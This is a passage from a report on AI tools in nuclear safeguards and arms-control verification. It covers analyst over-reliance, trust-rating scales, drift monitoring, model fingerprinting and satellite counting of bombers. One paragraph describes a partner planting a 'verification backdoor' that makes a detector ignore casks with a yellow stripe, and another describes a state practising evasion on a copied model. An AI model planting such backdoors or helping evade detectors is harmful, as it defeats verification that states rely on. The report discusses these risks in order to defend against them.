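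| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Correct judgements | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Answers accepted | 72% | 65% | 87% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, because most of the answers were right and accepting every one would have scored 70 per cent. But people shown the explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The design made this worse, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had instructed that AI to justify it. Still, many commercial tools produce similarly one-sided explanations. People shown the paragraphs caught the most errors overall. For lists and summaries, those shown the full article judged most accurately, significantly better than those shown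 the explanation but not clearly better than those shown the paragraphs. An analyst's tool should therefore show the retrieved paragraphs first, with the whole document one click away, and leave out the model's argument for its own answer.

Showing people how uncertain a model is has helped less than one might hope. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 192 people saw medical answers, half of them wrong, with uncertainty marked for the whole answer, for each step of reasoning, for each word, or not at all. None of the marks made people significantly more accurate. Marks on words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. Marks on reasoning steps cut the share of answers for which people opened a link from 56 to 32 per cent, apparently because people felt the answers had already been checked. The uncertainty estimates came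 from the model's own word probabilities or from asking it how sure it was. Such estimates are often overconfident, so better ones might have helped more. An inspectorate that displays uncertainty estimates should measure whether its analysts open fewer sources as a result.

Deadlines also encourage people to rely on AI more and check it less. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that sets out the evidence for each claim, participants had about twenty minutes. Over half mentioned lack of time, and one reported depending on the AI more and checking less because of it. These are self-reports, not a comparison with a group that had longer, but *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which tight deadlines made people think less carefully even without AI.

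At 33 seconds a claim, checking 40 summaries of six claims each takes 2.2 hours. If analysts have half an hour for this in the working day, they will check about 55 of the 240 claims, and if they choose the claims themselves, they will probably pick the ones that already look odd. The office would do better to have them check every claim that could change a finding, then use the remaining time on claims the software picks at random.

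## Recording, revising and defending the degree of reliance

If an office has its analysts check every claim that could change a finding, and a random selection of the others, it has decided how far to rely on its summarising tool. If nobody writes that decision down, the next analyst will inherit the tool without knowing how far to rely on it. The office will also struggle to notice when the decision is out of date, or to answer a state that disputes a finding and asks what part a machine played in it.

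### What the record should contain

A note that a model is "approved" is too vague to use, because the same detector may be safe for flagging pictures from one camera and unsafe for discarding pictures from another. Each record should cover one task, with the model in one role, under stated conditions. Here is an invented example for the camera above the fuel pond.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Find transport casks in pictures from camera 3, which takes one every ten minutes |
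| Role | Flagging; the inspector also looks at every sixth picture |
| Version | Model 2.3, threshold 0.4 |
| Test result | Two misses in 124 declared cask movements, so a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence |
| Known weakness | Misses rise to 11% when steam covers a third of the pond |
| Inspectors' results | They accept 97% of correct flags and spot 60% of casks in the unflagged pictures they open |
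| Not approved for | Other cameras; entries in a report unless the inspector has opened the picture |
| Expiry | After a year, or when anyone changes the camera, lamps, model or threshold |
| Fallback | Full review with motion detection |

The record should also include the reasons. If the operator installs a faster crane, looking at every sixth picture may no longer be enough, but only someone who knows why the inspectorate chose that interval will realise this. It is just as important to record gaps in the evidence. If nobody has tested the detector at night, the record should include the words "not tested at night", since a reader may otherwise assume that the overall miss rate applies.

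### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues at Sandia and Los Alamos have designed a scale for describing the evidence behind a model (*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, 2025). They rate an AI system for a particular task on five dimensions, each with four levels. At level 1, nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps a user decide how much to trust the system. The table condenses the criteria for the other levels.

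| | Level 2, basic | Level 3, systematic | Level 4, comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on at least one similar task | Systematic results on the task itself, with a measure of uncertainty | Results on everything relevant to the task, sources of uncertainty, and how well end users perform |
| Bias and robustness | Main sources of bias; one kind of bias and one of robustness measured | Several kinds measured; users know where not to use the system | All known kinds measured, with the error each bias adds |
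| Transparency | Users have a rough idea of how outputs arise | Users have an approximate but faithful idea | Users have an accurate idea and know the reasons for outputs |
| Safety and security | Some protection, which users can't verify | Tested protection against misuse; only trusted parties see inputs; known training data | Trusted parties manage all known threats |
| Usability | A basic interface and some documentation | A tested interface and full training | An interface tailored to each analyst |

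A system reaches a level only if it meets all the criteria for that level, so strong evidence for one criterion can't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, a system stays at level 1 if its developer has measured five kinds of bias but no kind of robustness.

The levels describe how well people have characterised a system, not how good it is. A detector that misses half of all casks can reach level 3 for performance if testers have measured its failures properly, while an excellent detector that nobody has tested stays at level 1.

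Steinmetz and colleagues regard level 4 as an aspiration for most systems, but they let users treat particular criteria as vital or irrelevant. An inspectorate should use that freedom, because from the start it needs a measurement of how well inspectors perform with the system and criteria for retraining the model. Both appear only at level 4, and the retraining criteria come from the paper's discussion of bias and robustness.

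### The ratings of GPT-4 and PhaseNet

Steinmetz and colleagues rated two systems as examples. One was ChatGPT running on GPT-4, which they rated on answering questions about nuclear science for an imagined nonproliferation analyst who reads reports to judge whether they are consistent with an agreement. That rating is now mainly of historical interest because language models have changed greatly since.

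PhaseNet is a deep-learning model that finds the arrival of seismic waves in a station's recording, which is the first step in detecting an event. The rated version was an ensemble trained on Italian data, for offline use on events in Italy.

| | GPT-4, nuclear questions | PhaseNet, Italian events |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | 2 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | 2 | 1 |
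| Usability | 3 | 1 |

GPT-4 got a 2 for performance because it had results on general science questions but not on a nuclear test set, and it gave users no measure of uncertainty. It got a 1 for transparency because its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, were private. PhaseNet got a 3 for performance because testers knew that it found about 80 per cent of arrivals, give or take 5 percentage points. Researchers had measured bias in its data but not the model's robustness, so it stayed at level 1 on the dimension that covers both, because a system must meet all the criteria for a level to reach it.

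The paper's rating charts seem to contradict its text because they include criteria that a system met at levels above its score, as the captions explain. For example, PhaseNet's public training data appear in the level 3 column for safety and security, although the text gives the system a 1. The text also refers to the charts by the wrong numbers. A verification body that adopts the format should print each score as a plain number and list any higher criteria separately.

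Analysts should not average the scores. GPT-4 would average 2.0 and PhaseNet 1.6, largely because ChatGPT was easier to use, but only PhaseNet's rating came with an error rate for the task. The evidence listed for GPT-4's performance was its rank on two public leaderboards, which doesn't show how often its answers are wrong.

Analysts need to know how many events the system will find, which they can't tell from PhaseNet's error rate alone. Suppose the software needs arrivals at three stations to build an event, and PhaseNet finds each arrival independently 80 per cent of the time. If five stations recorded the event, the software has a 94 per cent chance of building it. If only three did, as often happens with weak events, the chance falls to 51 per cent. Given the uncertainty in the 80 per cent figure, this chance could be from 42 to 61 per cent.

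A rating also stops applying when the task changes. An analyst who used the Italian version to search for a test in western China would have results only from a similar task, so the performance rating would drop to 2 even though the model had not changed. Ratings for language models can now rise. The 1,239 nuclear questions that Yuchi and colleagues put to nine models provide the test set that GPT-4 lacked, and a model with downloadable weights avoids the problem that kept GPT-4 at level 1 for transparency.

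Steinmetz and colleagues recommend that an expert familiar with the system do the scoring, and acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective. The person who knows a system best is often its developer, so a verification body should have two outsiders score the system separately and discuss any differences. It should also test whether the ratings change what analysts do. Steinmetz and colleagues call the scale a tremendously useful tool for discussion, but they don't report an experiment in which people who saw the ratings caught more errors than people who didn't.

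### Watching for drift

A test record shows how the model performed on the day of the test, but conditions change afterwards. Lenses get dirty, operators rearrange halls, and the word "cask" may come to cover a new design. Anderson and colleagues recommend monitoring the model in service by tracking the distribution of its scores, since a shift may mean that the data have changed, and by repeatedly checking whether the scores match the results. They describe the field as nascent, so an inspectorate can't buy an established method.

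Monitoring the inputs is the easiest check. Software can track the brightness and sharpness of the pictures and the number missing each day. If the operator replaces yellow lamps with white ones, the colour balance will jump overnight, and analysts can see the change before any cask has moved under the new light.

Scores need more care, because a serious failure can barely change the average. The camera above the pond takes 4,320 pictures in a 30-day month. If two casks each stand in view for six hours, they appear in 72 of those pictures. If dirt on the lens then lowers the score for cask pictures from 0.9 to 0.3, below the threshold in the record, the model misses every cask, but its average score over the month falls by only 0.01. The software should therefore track the scores for declared cask movements separately. A fall in the number of flags deserves as much attention as a rise, even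 though inspectors are more likely to complain about a rise.

Declared movements are also useful because the correct answer is known, so the inspectorate can compare the model's flags with the operator's declarations and count the misses. Suppose it decides to investigate whenever the model misses two or more of 20 declared movements. If the true miss rate is still 2 per cent, about 6 per cent of such groups will trigger an investigation by chance. If the rate has risen to 20 per cent, the rule will trigger an investigation 93 per cent of the time. If it has risen only to 5 per cent, the rule will do so about a quarter of the time, so it is reliable only for detecting large failures.

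At a plant with two movements a month, collecting 20 takes ten months, so the plant also needs inserted test pictures. These would also cover conditions that the operator avoids, since an operator who wanted to keep a failing detector in service could make every declared movement in clear air and good light.

### New versions of a model

A new version of a model can be better on average but worse on the cases that matter. In an invented test on 200 cask movements, the old version misses six and the new one misses three. The new version finds five movements that the old one missed, but it misses two that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur 23 per cent of the time, so the improvement may be luck. The two new misses may be more informative than the totals. If the cask was partly behind a crane in both, the new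 version may have a weakness that the old one didn't and that inspectors will not expect.

Running both versions side by side for a few months brings out such cases. This doubles the computing but not the inspectors' work, since they need to open only the pictures on which the versions disagree. When the new version replaces the old one, its record should start with its own test results. Models that inspectors keep retraining with new labels, like those from the European trainer, need a rule for how much retraining makes a new version. Without one, the model in use will gradually become different from the one that was tested, even though nobody has replaced it.

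The inspectorate also has to know that the version has not changed. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can store a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code. It can't do this when the model runs on a provider's servers. Anderson and colleagues note that users who can reach a model only through an interface may have to test it from outside. They could ask it the same 200 questions every week, but a language model's answers vary even when the version hasn't changed, so they would need to know the usual variation before treating a difference as a sign of a new version.

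### Agreeing beforehand when to rely on the model less

Inspectors with a backlog have a strong reason to keep using a doubtful model until someone proves that it has failed. The record should therefore name events that automatically reduce the model's role, without waiting for that proof. In the camera example, these could be two missed casks in 20, a change of lamps, or a month in which steam covers a third of the pond for more than ten hours. The inspector on duty should be able to switch to the fallback without asking permission. Restoring the model's role should take longer and require a new test, signed by someone who isn't responsible for the backlog.

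The inspectorate may also have to reopen findings it has already made. If a check in September shows that the detector has been missing casks, and the detector last passed a check in March, any review in between may be wrong. Reviewing all the pictures from those six months again, about 26,000, would take 36 hours at five seconds each. With monthly checks, the inspectorate would have to review only one month of pictures again, which would take six hours. It should set the interval between checks according to how much material it has time to review again. It also has to keep the pictures for at least that interval and record in each finding which model version contributed, so that it can identify the findings to reopen.

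### What a state can ask to see

The IAEA holds that people must draw the conclusions, but a state can still ask what those people relied on. If they relied on an unexplained flag, the state has good grounds to object, because nearly all flags for rare events are false. The state also has nothing specific to answer, because an operator can't explain a score of 0.93 the way they could explain an object in a photograph, perhaps as an empty maintenance container.

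The accuser's control over the model makes reliance on it harder to defend. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), which concerns very small nuclear tests, holds that verification should let all parties reach a conclusion with satisfying confidence. But it also observes that training the models is the only part of its method that the verifying party fully controls. A suspicious host will therefore worry about the training, in addition to any worry a suspicious verifier has about what the host has done to the test site.

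An inspectorate can show more than the flag, and each kind of evidence answers a different doubt.

| What the inspectorate shows | What a sceptical state can establish | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The original picture or signal | Whether the object or event is there | Whether the file is genuine |
| Test records | How often the model errs in such conditions | Whether this output is one of the errors |
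| A repeatable run | That this model produced this output from this file | Whether the output is correct |

The original picture is by far the strongest evidence. Once both sides can see a cask in it, the model's reliability hardly matters, because the model only found the picture. Accusations are therefore easier to defend than clearances. A picture can't show that no undeclared movement took place, so a neighbour who doubts that a state is complying has to rely on test records and the results of sampling unflagged material.

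Sometimes the inspectorate can't show the original either. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes research on information barriers, which remove secret design details from measurements of warheads while passing on as much other data as possible. If a barrier passed on only "warhead" or "not a warhead", nobody outside could check the underlying reading. The case would then rest on test records and both sides' confidence in the equipment, which are much weaker evidence than a photograph.

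For a repeatable run, the inspectorate gives the state the fingerprints of the model, its settings and its code before the inspection begins. In a dispute, it gives the files to a third party that both sides accept. The third party recalculates the fingerprints, runs the model on the stored picture and compares the output with the record. Different computers can produce slightly different scores, so the parties should agree on a tolerance. If the fingerprints match, nobody has swapped the model since the inspection, but it could still have been a poor model to begin with, or someone could have tampered with it before the first fingerprint was taken.

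Bandarra, in *Verification and Knowledge in a Nuclear Weapons Weapons World*, reports that Lyndon Burford, a researcher on nuclear transparency, made a similar suggestion at a panel at the United Nations in May 2026. Burford called the integrity of AI code an under-appreciated problem, because someone could hack the code or the AI could alter it. He suggested that cryptographic methods and open algorithms might let outsiders verify data, code and analysis without seeing sensitive raw data. He had civil society groups in mind, but inspectorates have the same need.

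### What disclosure gives away

Handing over the whole model would answer most questions about how it works, but it would also let a violator practise evading it. Suppose each disguise for a cask has a 2 per cent chance of fooling the detector. A state with a copy of the model can try 200 disguises in private, instead of in front of a live camera, where any failure may expose it. If the results are independent, it has a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

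Governments face the same problem with other intelligence. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a classified satellite picture of a failed Iranian missile launch. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) recounts how outside analysts used the picture's angle and shadows to work out which American satellite had probably taken it. The picture also showed that these satellites could distinguish details of about 10 centimetres, three times finer than most high-resolution commercial images. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that states hesitate to reveal violations if doing so would expose how they detected them.

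Inspected states have secrets to protect as well. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* argues that they accept monitoring more readily when the other side can show that it collects only what the agreement allows. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) discusses a precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights to carry only certified sensors with a set resolution. A resolution limit works because it restricts what the pictures can show. A promise that a model will look only for casks is much weaker, since anyone who holds the pictures can later run a different model on them.

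Building the model together would give both sides more confidence in its training, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a partner could plant a "verification backdoor" and then feign compliance. For instance, a jointly trained cask detector might have learned to ignore any cask with a yellow stripe. It would be safer for each side to train its own model on shared pictures and for both to examine the cases where the models disagree. A backdoor in one side's model would then show up as a disagreement, unless someone had planted it in the shared pictures.

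A reasonable compromise is to disclose the test's design, the number of cases and the overall error rates, but to keep the weights, the threshold and the list of known weaknesses confidential. The third party that repeats disputed runs could see all of these. An inspectorate can also disclose old versions after replacing them, if it has checked whether the new version shares their weaknesses.

### Verifying arms limits by satellite

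When New START expired, the United States and Russia lost their agreed system of inspections, and Russia also opposes intrusive inspections. Morić and Korda, from Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, propose an interim agreement that would keep the treaty's limits and verify them from space, an approach they call "cooperative technical means". Older agreements only required states not to interfere with each other's satellites, but this one would have them help those satellites observe, for example by opening a silo door at a time the other side chose.

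AI would have its clearest role at bomber bases:

1. Radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, photograph the base.
2. An algorithm detects the aircraft, classifies them and counts the nuclear bombers.
3. When the sky is clear, the system directs a sharper optical satellite at the base.
4. Remote inspectors read a code painted on each bomber and compare it with the declared location.

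This division of labour is sensible because the algorithm's count is open to dispute, while anyone with the picture can read the code. Morić and Korda also favour commercial images, which a state could publish as evidence of a violation without revealing what its own satellites can do. Their approach deals well with the problem of the unexplained flag for the large, visible objects that such an agreement would cover.

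The count alone would be a weak basis for an accusation. If a state has 60 bombers in the open and the algorithm detects each with a probability of 95 per cent, it will miss three on average. The total will commonly vary by a couple of aircraft from one pass to the next, so a change of two or three is little evidence that the number of bombers has changed. Repeated passes help if the errors are independent, since the chance of missing the same bomber three times is about one in 8,000, but they don't help to find a bomber that stays in a hangar.

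The codes can mislead too, because paint is easy to copy. A state could give two bombers the same code and keep one under cover whenever the other was outside. To reduce this risk, the parties could let each side choose a few days a year when all of the other side's bombers must stand in the open at the same time.

Morić and Korda acknowledge other limits. Satellites couldn't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy. The fins that mark a nuclear-capable B-52 are about 30 centimetres long, which is a single pixel in good commercial images. In one commercial picture of a submarine with open hatches, the five visible bumps could have been missiles in their canisters or protective seals. A better classifier can't recover detail that the picture doesn't contain, though it may still give a confident answer.

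They argue that with full cooperation, satellites could provide as much mutual transparency as New START did, but they accept that the system would at first be less likely to detect violations. As evidence that remote monitoring works, they cite a January 2025 assessment in which the American government stated with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, although Russia had suspended its participation nearly two years earlier. The government could draw on its own secret intelligence, so the assessment is better evidence for remote monitoring in general than for monitoring with AI and commercial images.

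One side might also reject the results. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who studies machine learning and satellite images, spoke on the same panel as Burford. According to Bandarra, she argued that data are not neutral, because whoever controls the sensors, the funding and the interpretation often decides which risks count as real. She was speaking about monitoring in general, but her point is a serious one for this proposal because the companies whose images Morić and Korda use are American or European, and Russia might not accept them as neutral sources.

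*Sara Al-Sayed*, a Union of Concerned Scientists staff profile, says that her research covers how bias in training data might affect the interpretation of data on strategic weapons. Suppose developers trained an algorithm on far more pictures of American bombers than of Russian ones, and it found 98 per cent of the American bombers but only 90 per cent of the Russian ones. If each side had 60 bombers, it would miss about one American aircraft and six Russian ones. An American analyst might suspect Russia of hiding five bombers, when the cause was the choice of training pictures. Each side should therefore supply test pictures of its own aircraft, and the testers should report the error rates for each side's aircraft separately.

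Morić and Korda would have a joint commission settle disputes, as New START did. They argue that inspections rarely uncover a direct violation, and that a party's refusal to clarify is a better sign of one. On that view, a model's flag needs only to justify a question, not an accusation. A well-tested model could meet that standard, as long as false alarms don't lead to so many questions that a state can plausibly call them harassment and refuse to answer. The commission could guard against that by agreeing, before the first satellite pass, on the algorithm's version, its threshold and a yearly limit on questions.
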